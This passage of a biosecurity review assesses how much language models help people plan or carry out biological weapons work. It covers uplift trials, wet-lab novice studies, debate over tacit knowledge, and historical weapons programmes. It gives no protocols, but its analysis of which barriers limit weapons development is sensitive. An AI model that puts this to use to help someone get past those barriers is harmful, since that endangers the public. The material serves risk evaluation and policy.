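| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 |
| 40% | 76% | 36 |

In other trials, participants wrote whole plans of attack and experts graded them. The early trials found no clear effect from access to a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared plans by people who had a language model and the internet with plans by people who had only the internet. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

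In the same year, OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of them a version of GPT-4. The model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. These gains were not statistically significant either, so the trial is only weak evidence that people who already know the subject get more out of a model.

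Trials with later models found larger effects. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people. One group had basic internet resources, and another could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed scoring guide. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift notable and report that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. They also point out that the groups were extremely small. One unusually able participant in a group of eight can change the average considerably.

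Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its safety tests of that model, describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. They had far more training than the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. Those who used a model earned 64% of the available marks for a written plan, while those with only the internet earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. This result suggests that models can add to expertise as well as partly replace it.

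The change from no clear effect in 2024 to a large one in 2026 probably reflects better models, but the trials also differed in their tasks, scoring guides and participants' backgrounds. RAND's participants had to work around refusals, whereas Anthropic removed the safeguards from the model in its 2025 trial. A company that tests its own product also chooses the task and how to mark it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 essay, urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. According to the essay, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so its assessment now concentrates on whether models can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

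Judgement may be a bigger limit than knowledge. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, records that a panel of at least twelve experts gave the model a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift. The model saved them meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. It also had trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones and tended to propose complicated solutions over practical ones. A beginner would struggle to make up for this weakness, because spotting an unworkable idea usually takes experience of trying some. Even in the trial with PhD-level biologists, the graders did not consider the best plans fully viable, and nobody had yet tried to carry one out.

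## Laboratory trials with novices

To find out whether a model helps with hands-on steps, researchers have to put beginners in a laboratory and count how many succeed. Few have done so, because such trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues, who published their trial in February 2026, noted that earlier public studies of hands-on work were either brief or had at most ten participants.

### The Active Site trial

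Hong and colleagues ran their trial for Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants worked independently for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, and received hourly pay.

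Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but few had done much laboratory work, with 84% scoring ten or less out of 30 on a survey of practical experience. They weren't representative of the public, however. Those who took a test of reasoning with patterns averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100, which is higher than roughly five in six people.

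The trial had five tasks: pipetting (measuring out small amounts of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core series, which models making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were standard and low-risk, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate for safety. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

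The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet group's computers. Both groups could read online forums but couldn't post on them, send email or use messaging apps, so nobody could ask another person for help. Everyone took the same four-hour lesson in using language models before learning which group they were in. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so refusals should have mattered less than in RAND's trial of attack planning.

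Participants knew whether they had access to models, but the people who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected samples labelled with codes and mixed the two groups' samples before assessment. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who succeeded at all three core tasks. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, but before they learned who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour either group.

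### Success rates

Four people with models and five without completed the core sequence.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
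| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The P value for the core sequence was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, there would be a 75.9% chance of a result at least this favourable to them. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its P value is below 0.05. None of the differences in the table met that threshold, though cell culture came close at 0.059.

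There is some further evidence that models helped with cell culture. The model group succeeded about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so the two groups are no longer exactly those formed by random assignment. The tests were also one-sided, checking only for improvement, which makes significance easier to reach, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

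More than half of the beginners in the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher, although people traditionally learn it from a mentor because it depends on tacit knowledge. Either the internet supplied much of what a mentor would have told them, or they could pick it up by practising alone.

### What nine successes can show

The trial was large for its kind but had too few successes to measure the models' effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

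Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If two more people with models had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

Within the confidence interval, the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter of what it was without them or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate. In percentage points, the interval runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. The 22-point gain that the planners had assumed is therefore very unlikely, as is the 15-point gain that experts and experienced forecasters predicted in a companion survey.

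But both of those expectations were that the success rate would a little more than double, and the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. The novices did much worse than expected with or without models, and doubling a very low rate adds few people. The trial is therefore good evidence that models didn't greatly increase the number of novices who could have completed these tasks in eight weeks in 2025, but weaker evidence about how much models multiply a person's chances.

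Nine participants finished the core sequence, more than the simple chain formula would predict. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had finished the sequence. If success at those two tasks were independent, about four of the 153 participants would have finished. The actual number was higher presumably because the same people tended to be skilled or persistent at both tasks.

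After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86% for a typical task and 78% for the core sequence.

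A modest benefit is therefore the most likely explanation of the data, and a tripling is improbable. No effect, or a slightly harmful one, remains possible. The researchers added this analysis after finding that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than a comparison they had registered in advance, although it uses far more of the data.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models from the same period raised novices' accuracy on computer tasks 3.4-fold, which is above the top of this interval. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. But the computer study and the laboratory trial used different tasks and participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

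### Progress short of success

To measure how far people got on tasks they didn't finish, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead on all except the final step of molecular cloning. More people in the model group also started the tasks.

This is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so an early lead tends to show up again at every later step. A further analysis accounted for this by comparing how far each person got in each task. The probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

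The researchers had also registered a halfway mark for each task in advance. The model group did better on three of the four tasks, and the largest relative difference was in RNA quantification, where 18.2% of people with models and 9.2% of those without got at least halfway. The groups were almost equal on virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant.

If people with models get further in eight weeks, more of them might finish in sixteen. Or models may mainly help people get started, when most of the work is reading and choosing an approach, and help less as the work becomes more practical. The trial can't show which is right, because too few people reached the last steps of the harder tasks.

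### How participants used the models

Participants with access to the models sent them an average of 23 messages a day and spent more time with them than on any single website. They also searched the internet less than the other group. Their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). About 40% never uploaded a picture, although the models could analyse photographs of an experiment.

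YouTube's high ratings may partly reflect how the survey counted answers, since participants with access to models could split their votes among three companies' products. But these participants kept watching videos throughout the trial, which suggests that text did not replace demonstration.

Between the second week and the eighth, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so those with models were probably disappointed in the models and not just frustrated by the difficulty of the work.

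Heavier users did not do significantly better. For cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of additional use, but the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have raised the odds considerably or lowered them somewhat. The researchers also did not assign people to use the models more or less, and someone who is struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

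Previous experience with biology or language models didn't predict success at cell culture either. Reasoning ability did, and the odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score on the pattern test. Since the participants scored well above average on that test, a more typical group of beginners might have done worse.

### What the trial left out

Participants worked in a laboratory that was already equipped and stocked, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. Some tasks, particularly cloning, were also simpler than their real counterparts. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the participants who succeeded could have set up a working laboratory or completed a whole project alone.

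Under the chain formula, the omitted steps would lower both groups' success rates without changing the ratio between them, unless models helped with those steps too. In that case, the trial understates the uplift for the whole project.

Other conditions made the work harder than it might be outside the trial. Participants couldn't study at home, consult a knowledgeable friend or continue after eight weeks. They had only general-purpose models and no software designed for laboratory work. The researchers advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

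METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation where one of the trial's senior authors works, adds that such a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people can get it to do it. People may get better at using a model even if the model stays the same. The trial also covered only one kind of threat, a novice working alone. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

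The trial settled a disagreement among experts about how much novices could do in a laboratory without AI. Later trials can compare their results with this measured baseline.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no experience of wet-lab work attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

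| Outcome | Internet and model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the procedure on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the intended product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With ten people, the apparent threefold uplift in the first row is weak evidence that the model helped. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. For the confirmed products, the figure is 50%. The gap also narrowed after the second attempt, as expected from the retry formula, but one or two people account for the whole change.

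Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted everyone to get as far as possible through the procedure, because the pilot was mainly a test of how to run such a study. They concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift, since most people managed it without a model. They also concluded that very few people should be able to complete a good test with only the internet.

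The Active Site trial nearly met that condition and showed its drawback. When a task is so hard that hardly anyone finishes it, with or without a model, the final success rates show little. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend splitting a procedure into parts and letting people attempt each part even if they failed the one before, which would give results for every part.

They place less weight on statistical significance than on watching how people use a model. In an early version of the study, volunteers could talk to a model by voice and video, but they generally found this distracting and went back to text. In the final version, some users of o1 found its answers so detailed that reading them slowed their work. A thorough answer would score well on a written test, but a beginner in the middle of an experiment may need a short one.

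### AISI's unpublished studies

AISI is more positive about how much models can help novices in the laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" in its internal studies, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on written questions about experiments that had gone wrong, and AISI presents the novices' results as evidence that this troubleshooting skill carries over to real work.

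The report doesn't name the tasks, give the number of participants or describe a comparison group, so the successes aren't evidence of uplift. Five people in the Active Site trial completed the core sequence with only the internet, and if they had been using a model, it would have been easy to credit the model.

AISI's finding about heavier use may be compatible with the Active Site trial despite the apparent contradiction. The trial's interval was wide enough to include a substantial benefit. People who get further in an experiment also have more results to ask about, so success can lead to heavy use as well as result from it.

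### Trials with newer models

Participants in the Active Site trial mostly used models that are now well over a year old, and they got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few weeks of the trial. According to METR, companies released four leading models during the trial. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, but a developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it.

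METR therefore proposes running trials about every six months, separately from product releases, to check whether the faster written tests still predict practical performance. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading set of biology questions. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is easy once the participants are in place. METR considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than money.

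A search in early December 2026 found no published results from a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the AI developer Reflection, says that the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage. In the trial Reflection has completed, novices had five hours to write a plan with one of two models and did no laboratory work. The group was small and one participant's result was far from the others, so the trial provides little evidence even about planning.

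A repeat of the Active Site trial might find a larger effect. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed participants' conversations with the 2025 models and found several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

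## Was the obstacle wrong advice or missing skill?

The models may have helped so little in the Active Site trial because the beginners lacked the manual skill to use good advice, in which case a better model would change little. It is also possible that the advice was bad. The result would then describe the models of 2025 and might already be out of date.

Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, tried to determine whether the obstacle was wrong advice or missing skill. They used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants had done, and read their conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task that begins with decisions made at a computer and ends with work at the bench. The decisions need no manual skill, so a language model should be most useful there.

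### Recounting one task

Sixty of the 77 people in the model group requested materials for this task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as requesting the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. By that count, 44 people had the right plan and still failed, which suggests that manual skill was the barrier.

But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right, so their requests don't show what they went on to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used the laboratory notebooks to record what each participant did in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. Twenty-seven people, including the four whom the original coding had marked as wrong, had made a choice that could not have worked. Another four had got a second decision wrong. That left 29 people with a workable plan.

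| | Original coding | Notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made workable choices | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after workable choices | 21% | 41% |
| Failures after a wrong choice | 4 | 31 |
| Failures after workable choices | 44 | 17 |

The original coding put 92% of the 48 failures after the planning stage. The notebooks put 35% there.

By a simple calculation with the chain formula, wrong choices and failures at the bench held the group back about equally. About 78% of the group requested materials, 48% of those made workable choices, and 41% of those succeeded at the bench, which multiplies to the observed 16%. If all 60 had made workable choices and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. If the choices had stayed the same but nobody had failed at the bench, 29 would have.

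The estimate of 25 assumes that the people who chose wrongly were as skilled at the bench as those who chose well. They may not have been, since people who are good at one step are often good at others. In the worst case, all 31 would have failed even if they had chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be determined from the records, which is why they say the success rate at the bench could be "as high as" 41%. That rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 29 people, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 26% to 59%.

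The count of failures caused by poor bench skills is uncertain too, because some of the 17 people with workable plans may have followed bad advice at a later step or run out of time.

The recount also covers only the model group. People with only the internet completed this task slightly more often. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the coding that later turned out to be too generous, judging by the notebooks. The internet group may have made just as many wrong choices. If so, the models failed to solve an existing problem rather than creating one, which is a milder failure of advice.

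The model was not always to blame for a wrong choice. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave wrong answers in this task and that participants had difficulty getting accurate ones. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the 2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. A beginner who leaves out an important detail may get a bad answer from a model that would give an expert a good one. This failure comes from the beginner's lack of knowledge and has nothing to do with manual skill.

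Newer models avoid several of these mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues, quoted in *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026), conclude that a current model could have given more help than the 2025 models did. The counts give some idea of how much more uplift a new trial might find for this one task. Perfect advice on the planning decisions might have doubled the number of successes, but a larger increase would also have required people to do better at the bench.

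Even if a newer model answers an old question correctly, a beginner may not ask the question, believe the answer or carry it out. MATS's *Active Site*, a page about research fellowships with the trial's team, mentions a new 2026 study of novices that will provide chat logs and weekly notebook entries. Researchers could use those records to repeat the recount for newer models, ideally in both groups.

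### Routine skill and expert judgment

Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, SecureBio published a more general argument about the barrier, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from routine laboratory work to the judgment of an experienced scientist. Routine work means following documented instructions, with fewer errors after practice. Expert judgment includes working out why something has failed in a way that no document describes. They argue that using one term for both makes the whole barrier seem as hard to overcome as its hardest part.

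Collins classified tacit knowledge by why people haven't put it into words. Jia and colleagues classify it by how hard it is to acquire, so skills grouped together in one classification can be separated in the other. Most six-year-olds can tie a shoelace but not play the violin, though both are somatic skills. If we know only that a skill is somatic, we can conclude that reading won't be enough to learn it, but almost nothing about how many people have it.

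They conclude from this that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak basis for security. Their claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. In a passage quoted in *October 2026 links* (Turner, 2026), they say they are not claiming that anyone who learns basic laboratory skills will immediately be well equipped to develop weapons.

The trial supports the distinction. About four in five participants passed the easiest task and about one in twelve passed the hardest, so no single "tacit knowledge barrier" describes both. But the tasks also differed in length and in when participants could start them, so the lower success rates don't measure expert judgment alone. Completing a sequence of tasks is also much harder than passing a separate one. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the sequence, and they worked in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

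The recount doesn't fit either end of the scale well. More than half of the people who requested materials went wrong on decisions that required no manual skill and could have been explained in writing. At least part of what they lacked was explicit knowledge, which in many cases the models lacked too. Before the recount, it would have been natural to attribute their failures to a lack of tacit knowledge.

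RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) goes further than Jia and colleagues. It argues that safety assessments underestimate the danger when they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to the summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), it argues that tacit knowledge can be broken down into separate capabilities, each of which a model might be able to explain.

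As Polanyi pointed out about teaching, describing the parts of a skill doesn't give a pupil the whole. Under the RAND paper's definition, knowledge is no longer tacit once someone has expressed it in words. Any part of a skill that a model can explain is therefore not tacit, but the remaining part may still be large. Only a trial in which people attempt the work can show how much remains.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also believes that language models can substitute for know-how that used to take decades to acquire. No trial has shown an effect of that size. Active Site interprets its results as signs that models modestly helped novices with tasks involving tacit knowledge, and the data would not support a much stronger claim.

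Deciding what a messy result means is an everyday task that falls between routine work and expert judgment. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of this in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because earlier tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A high score would be evidence that a model can supply some of the judgment a beginner lacks, but not that the beginner can produce a sample worth interpreting.

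### The problem of checking advice

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, made the opposing case before SecureBio's essay came out. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that novices cannot tell whether a model's guidance is right. She also argues that even error-free guidance is only explicit information, which gives them neither laboratory skill nor the experience to adapt a procedure to local conditions.

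The recount is good evidence for the first point. Participants could try as often as they liked, but 31 of them still based their last attempt on an unworkable choice. When an experiment fails, a beginner can't easily tell whether the plan or their technique was at fault, and may spend weeks practising a technique that was never the problem. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or know what to ask next. They offer this as one reason why models in other studies have appeared more useful to trained researchers.

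How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a project relies on ten pieces of advice, all of which must be right. A novice catches no errors, and an expert catches and corrects four out of five. These invented figures give the chance that the project ends up with ten correct pieces of advice:

| Accuracy of each piece of advice | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 82% |
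| 99% | 90% | 98% |

The expert is more than twice as likely as the novice to end up with a sound plan when using the less accurate model, but has almost no advantage with the more accurate one. Novices' inability to check advice is therefore a real barrier, but it shrinks as models improve, even if novices learn nothing. Anyone who relied on this barrier in 2025 would have to measure it again for each new generation of models.

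Deferring to the models helped in the written tests by Zhang and colleagues, but it would have worked poorly in the laboratory task, where the models were often wrong. Whether deferring helps or harms a novice depends on the model's accuracy, which a novice can't judge well.

Better models don't remove the problem entirely, because a model has only the information about a particular laboratory that the user gives it, and a beginner may not notice the detail that matters. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects that even experts, who can interpret a model's suggestions better, would have to test them in the laboratory.

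Her second point, that instructions do not confer skill, is harder to assess. Seventeen people had workable plans and still failed, which is consistent with it. But 12 people with little laboratory experience had a workable plan and completed the task. Instructions alone did not make them competent, and she doesn't deny that people learn by practising. The trial shows that some beginners could reach the required standard in eight weeks, given paid time, a stocked laboratory and no teacher. A forecast depends less on whether text confers skill than on how many people would get the practice and under what conditions.

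Jia and colleagues and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree less about these facts than their titles suggest. Both sides accept that expert judgment is a real barrier and takes years to develop. They differ on which part of the work to measure. Jia and colleagues consider how difficult each skill is to acquire, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley looks at a whole weapons programme, including know-how that exists only in teams. A trial of individual novices at separate tasks can help show how hard those skills are to acquire, but it wasn't designed to assess a whole programme.

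SecureBio's two publications are also not independent of each other, because they share an author, Nelly Mak. But the recount doesn't depend on the essay's argument, and anyone with access to the notebooks could check it.

### Partly trained people

Some biosecurity writers think the attention to novices is misplaced, and that the people to worry about already have some training and lack only a particular piece of knowledge. These people can ask better questions, spot many of a model's mistakes and do much of the practical work. They would benefit from an imperfect model sooner than novices would, so a trial with novices would reveal the risk late.

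The engine example shows why the argument is plausible and why "expert uplift" is too broad a name for it. Suppose a specialist in old tractors joins the beginner and the mechanic, with a 0.9 chance of success at every step, including the two knowledge steps. Advice raises the chance of success at each knowledge step to 0.95 for all three.

| Restorer | Without advice | With advice | Gain in percentage points |
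|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1.35% | 4.9% | 3.5 |
| Mechanic new to old tractors | 18% | 66% | 48 |
| Specialist | 59% | 66% | 7 |

If a model contributes only information, the people who gain most from it are those who have the skill but lack the knowledge. Leading specialists already know most of what it could tell them, so a trial that recruited only specialists could find little uplift and miss the people who would benefit most. Specialists would gain more if the model also saved them time or gave them new ideas.

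In the example, advice to one mechanic produces as many extra successes as advice to 13.5 beginners. The usual reply is that novices are far more numerous. Beginners would account for more of the increase only if they outnumbered mechanics by more than 13.5 to one, which they certainly would among the general public. But this threshold rises quickly with the number of practical steps. One more step at which the mechanic has a 0.9 chance of success and the beginner 0.2 would raise it to about 61, and two such steps would raise it to about 273. The same effect led Sandberg and Nelson to expect powerful actors to dominate when a chain is long.

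So which side is right depends on the length of the chain, each group's success rate at each step and the number in each group who would try. Nobody has measured all three, and neither the number of people nor their skill is enough on its own to settle the argument.

Anthropic's 2026 trial with PhD-level biologists fits the view that trained people can make good use of a model, as does OpenAI's 2024 trial, though more weakly. Both trials tested written work, so neither shows what trained people could do with a model in the lab.

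The Active Site trial provides little evidence on this. In the one task with enough successes for the analysis, Hong and colleagues tested whether the models' effect depended on participants' biology experience, and found no significant difference (P = 0.27). But they had admitted only people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, a range so narrow that any difference would be hard to detect.

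As of early December 2026, no public wet-lab trial has tested experts. Such a trial would be difficult partly because experts differ so much that two small groups would rarely be comparable. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert do two matched tasks in random order, one with a model and one without, and comparing that expert's two results. MATS lists expert uplift only as an area that Active Site's team is considering. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is sceptical of the alarm about AI but wants policy to be based on observing working scientists, including what they can do with AI tools and where they get stuck.

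The result would affect which risks deserve the most attention. In the passage that Turner quotes, Rodriguez and colleagues reason that if tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier for novices, biosecurity should focus more on insiders, who already have that knowledge.

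## Teams, organisations and past weapons programmes

The Active Site trial measured individuals, so the evidence about collective tacit knowledge comes mainly from history. A past project has no comparison group, and its failure usually has several possible explanations. But historical cases cover whole projects, including years of organising that no trial could fit in.

### The laser builders

The clearest case is the laser that British laboratories couldn't build from written sources alone. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill of building it spread from a Canadian defence laboratory. There were few other obstacles. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether the laser worked.

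Collins mapped twelve links through which laboratories had passed on useful knowledge. Four involved someone moving between laboratories, for example as a visiting fellow or a student, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls. After a first visit, a laboratory often built a laser that didn't work, then made more visits. Every laboratory that taught another had already built a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

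Even the successful laboratories didn't fully understand why their lasers worked. One supplied equations for the shape of a part and gave the impression that the part had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard found it impossible. But another British laboratory had filed the part roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

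In a later interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that a circuit diagram does not show that a certain heavy component has to be close to the top of the laser. Someone working only from the diagram would naturally put the component on the bench, and the laser would not work, but someone who had visited another laboratory would build a frame to hold it in the right place.

Rivalry between the universities kept some knowledge from spreading, and one scientist told Collins that he gave visitors the truth "but not the whole truth". Collins acknowledged that the field he had chosen was unusual because it was so new that nobody had learned its techniques as a student. He didn't rule out that someone might build the laser from published sources. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but the American laboratory that tried to follow it first telephoned the authors to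 check the measurements.

### A design that nobody had to build

The Nth Country Experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the 1960s, American analysts used "Nth country" for whichever state would next acquire nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, the laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took three. A veteran weapons designer then told the physicists that their design would have worked.

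To exclude tacit knowledge, the organisers let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no facial expression could reveal anything.

The report on the Nth Country Experiment attracted wide attention in 2003. *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes it as an official study that found essentially no secrets left in nuclear weapon design. But the physicists only had to produce a design. The organisers had excluded problems of engineering and fabrication, and nobody had to obtain materials, manage a workforce or make anything. Three people produced the design, whereas the report's cost estimate assumed several hundred employees just to produce the nuclear material. The National Security Archive considers access to that material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

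James Frank, who edited the report, placed the three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Unlike the wartime designers, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research.

The result is compatible with Collins's because the laser builders needed a working device, while the physicists needed a document that would convince experts. The experiment is good evidence that very able people could produce a design without secret information, even in the 1960s, but it provides almost no evidence about execution. Frank made a similar distinction in briefings on the project. He recalled that after the war many people believed in a secret that could reach another country on a few pieces of paper. Most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder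 to transfer.

### Uninventing a weapon

If building a weapon depends on skills that only people carry, a society can lose the ability to build it. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this could happen if design work stopped and no new generation learned it. Nuclear weapons would then be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". The physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a weapon would have to repeat something like the original invention.

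The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence from the Soviet and British bomb programmes. The Soviet programme had Stalin's full support, some of Europe's best physicists and a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy. It still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The British also took longer than the Americans, although several of their scientists had worked on the American project.

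These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, producing the nuclear material took a massive effort in a country devastated by the war.

The United States opened Livermore as its second weapons laboratory in 1952. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis writes that Livermore's designers had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, yet their first two tests failed. They were deliberately trying something new, so inexperience only partly explains the failures. Dennis reports that an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years to become a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only 50 people at that level even at the height of the Cold War.

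Weapons programmes have already lost some of their know-how. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued the sceptical side in the dispute over novices. One of her examples is a material for American missile warheads. The government ran into difficulties and rising costs when it tried to make the material again in the early 2000s, after many specialists had retired.

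MacKenzie and Spinardi granted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and they did not claim that uninvention would make anyone safe for good. Dennis similarly calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", because it makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, institutions and public meaning.

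### A transfer between Soviet institutes

The laser laboratories had reasons to hold things back from one another, but in the Soviet biological weapons programme the institute sending its work was supposed to help the recipient succeed. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a weapon that a Russian institute designed and a facility in Kazakhstan had to produce. The facility received samples and extensive written instructions, but its staff couldn't produce the weapon until a team of the original scientists came to work beside them.

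That filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments. Reaching production took five years in all, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

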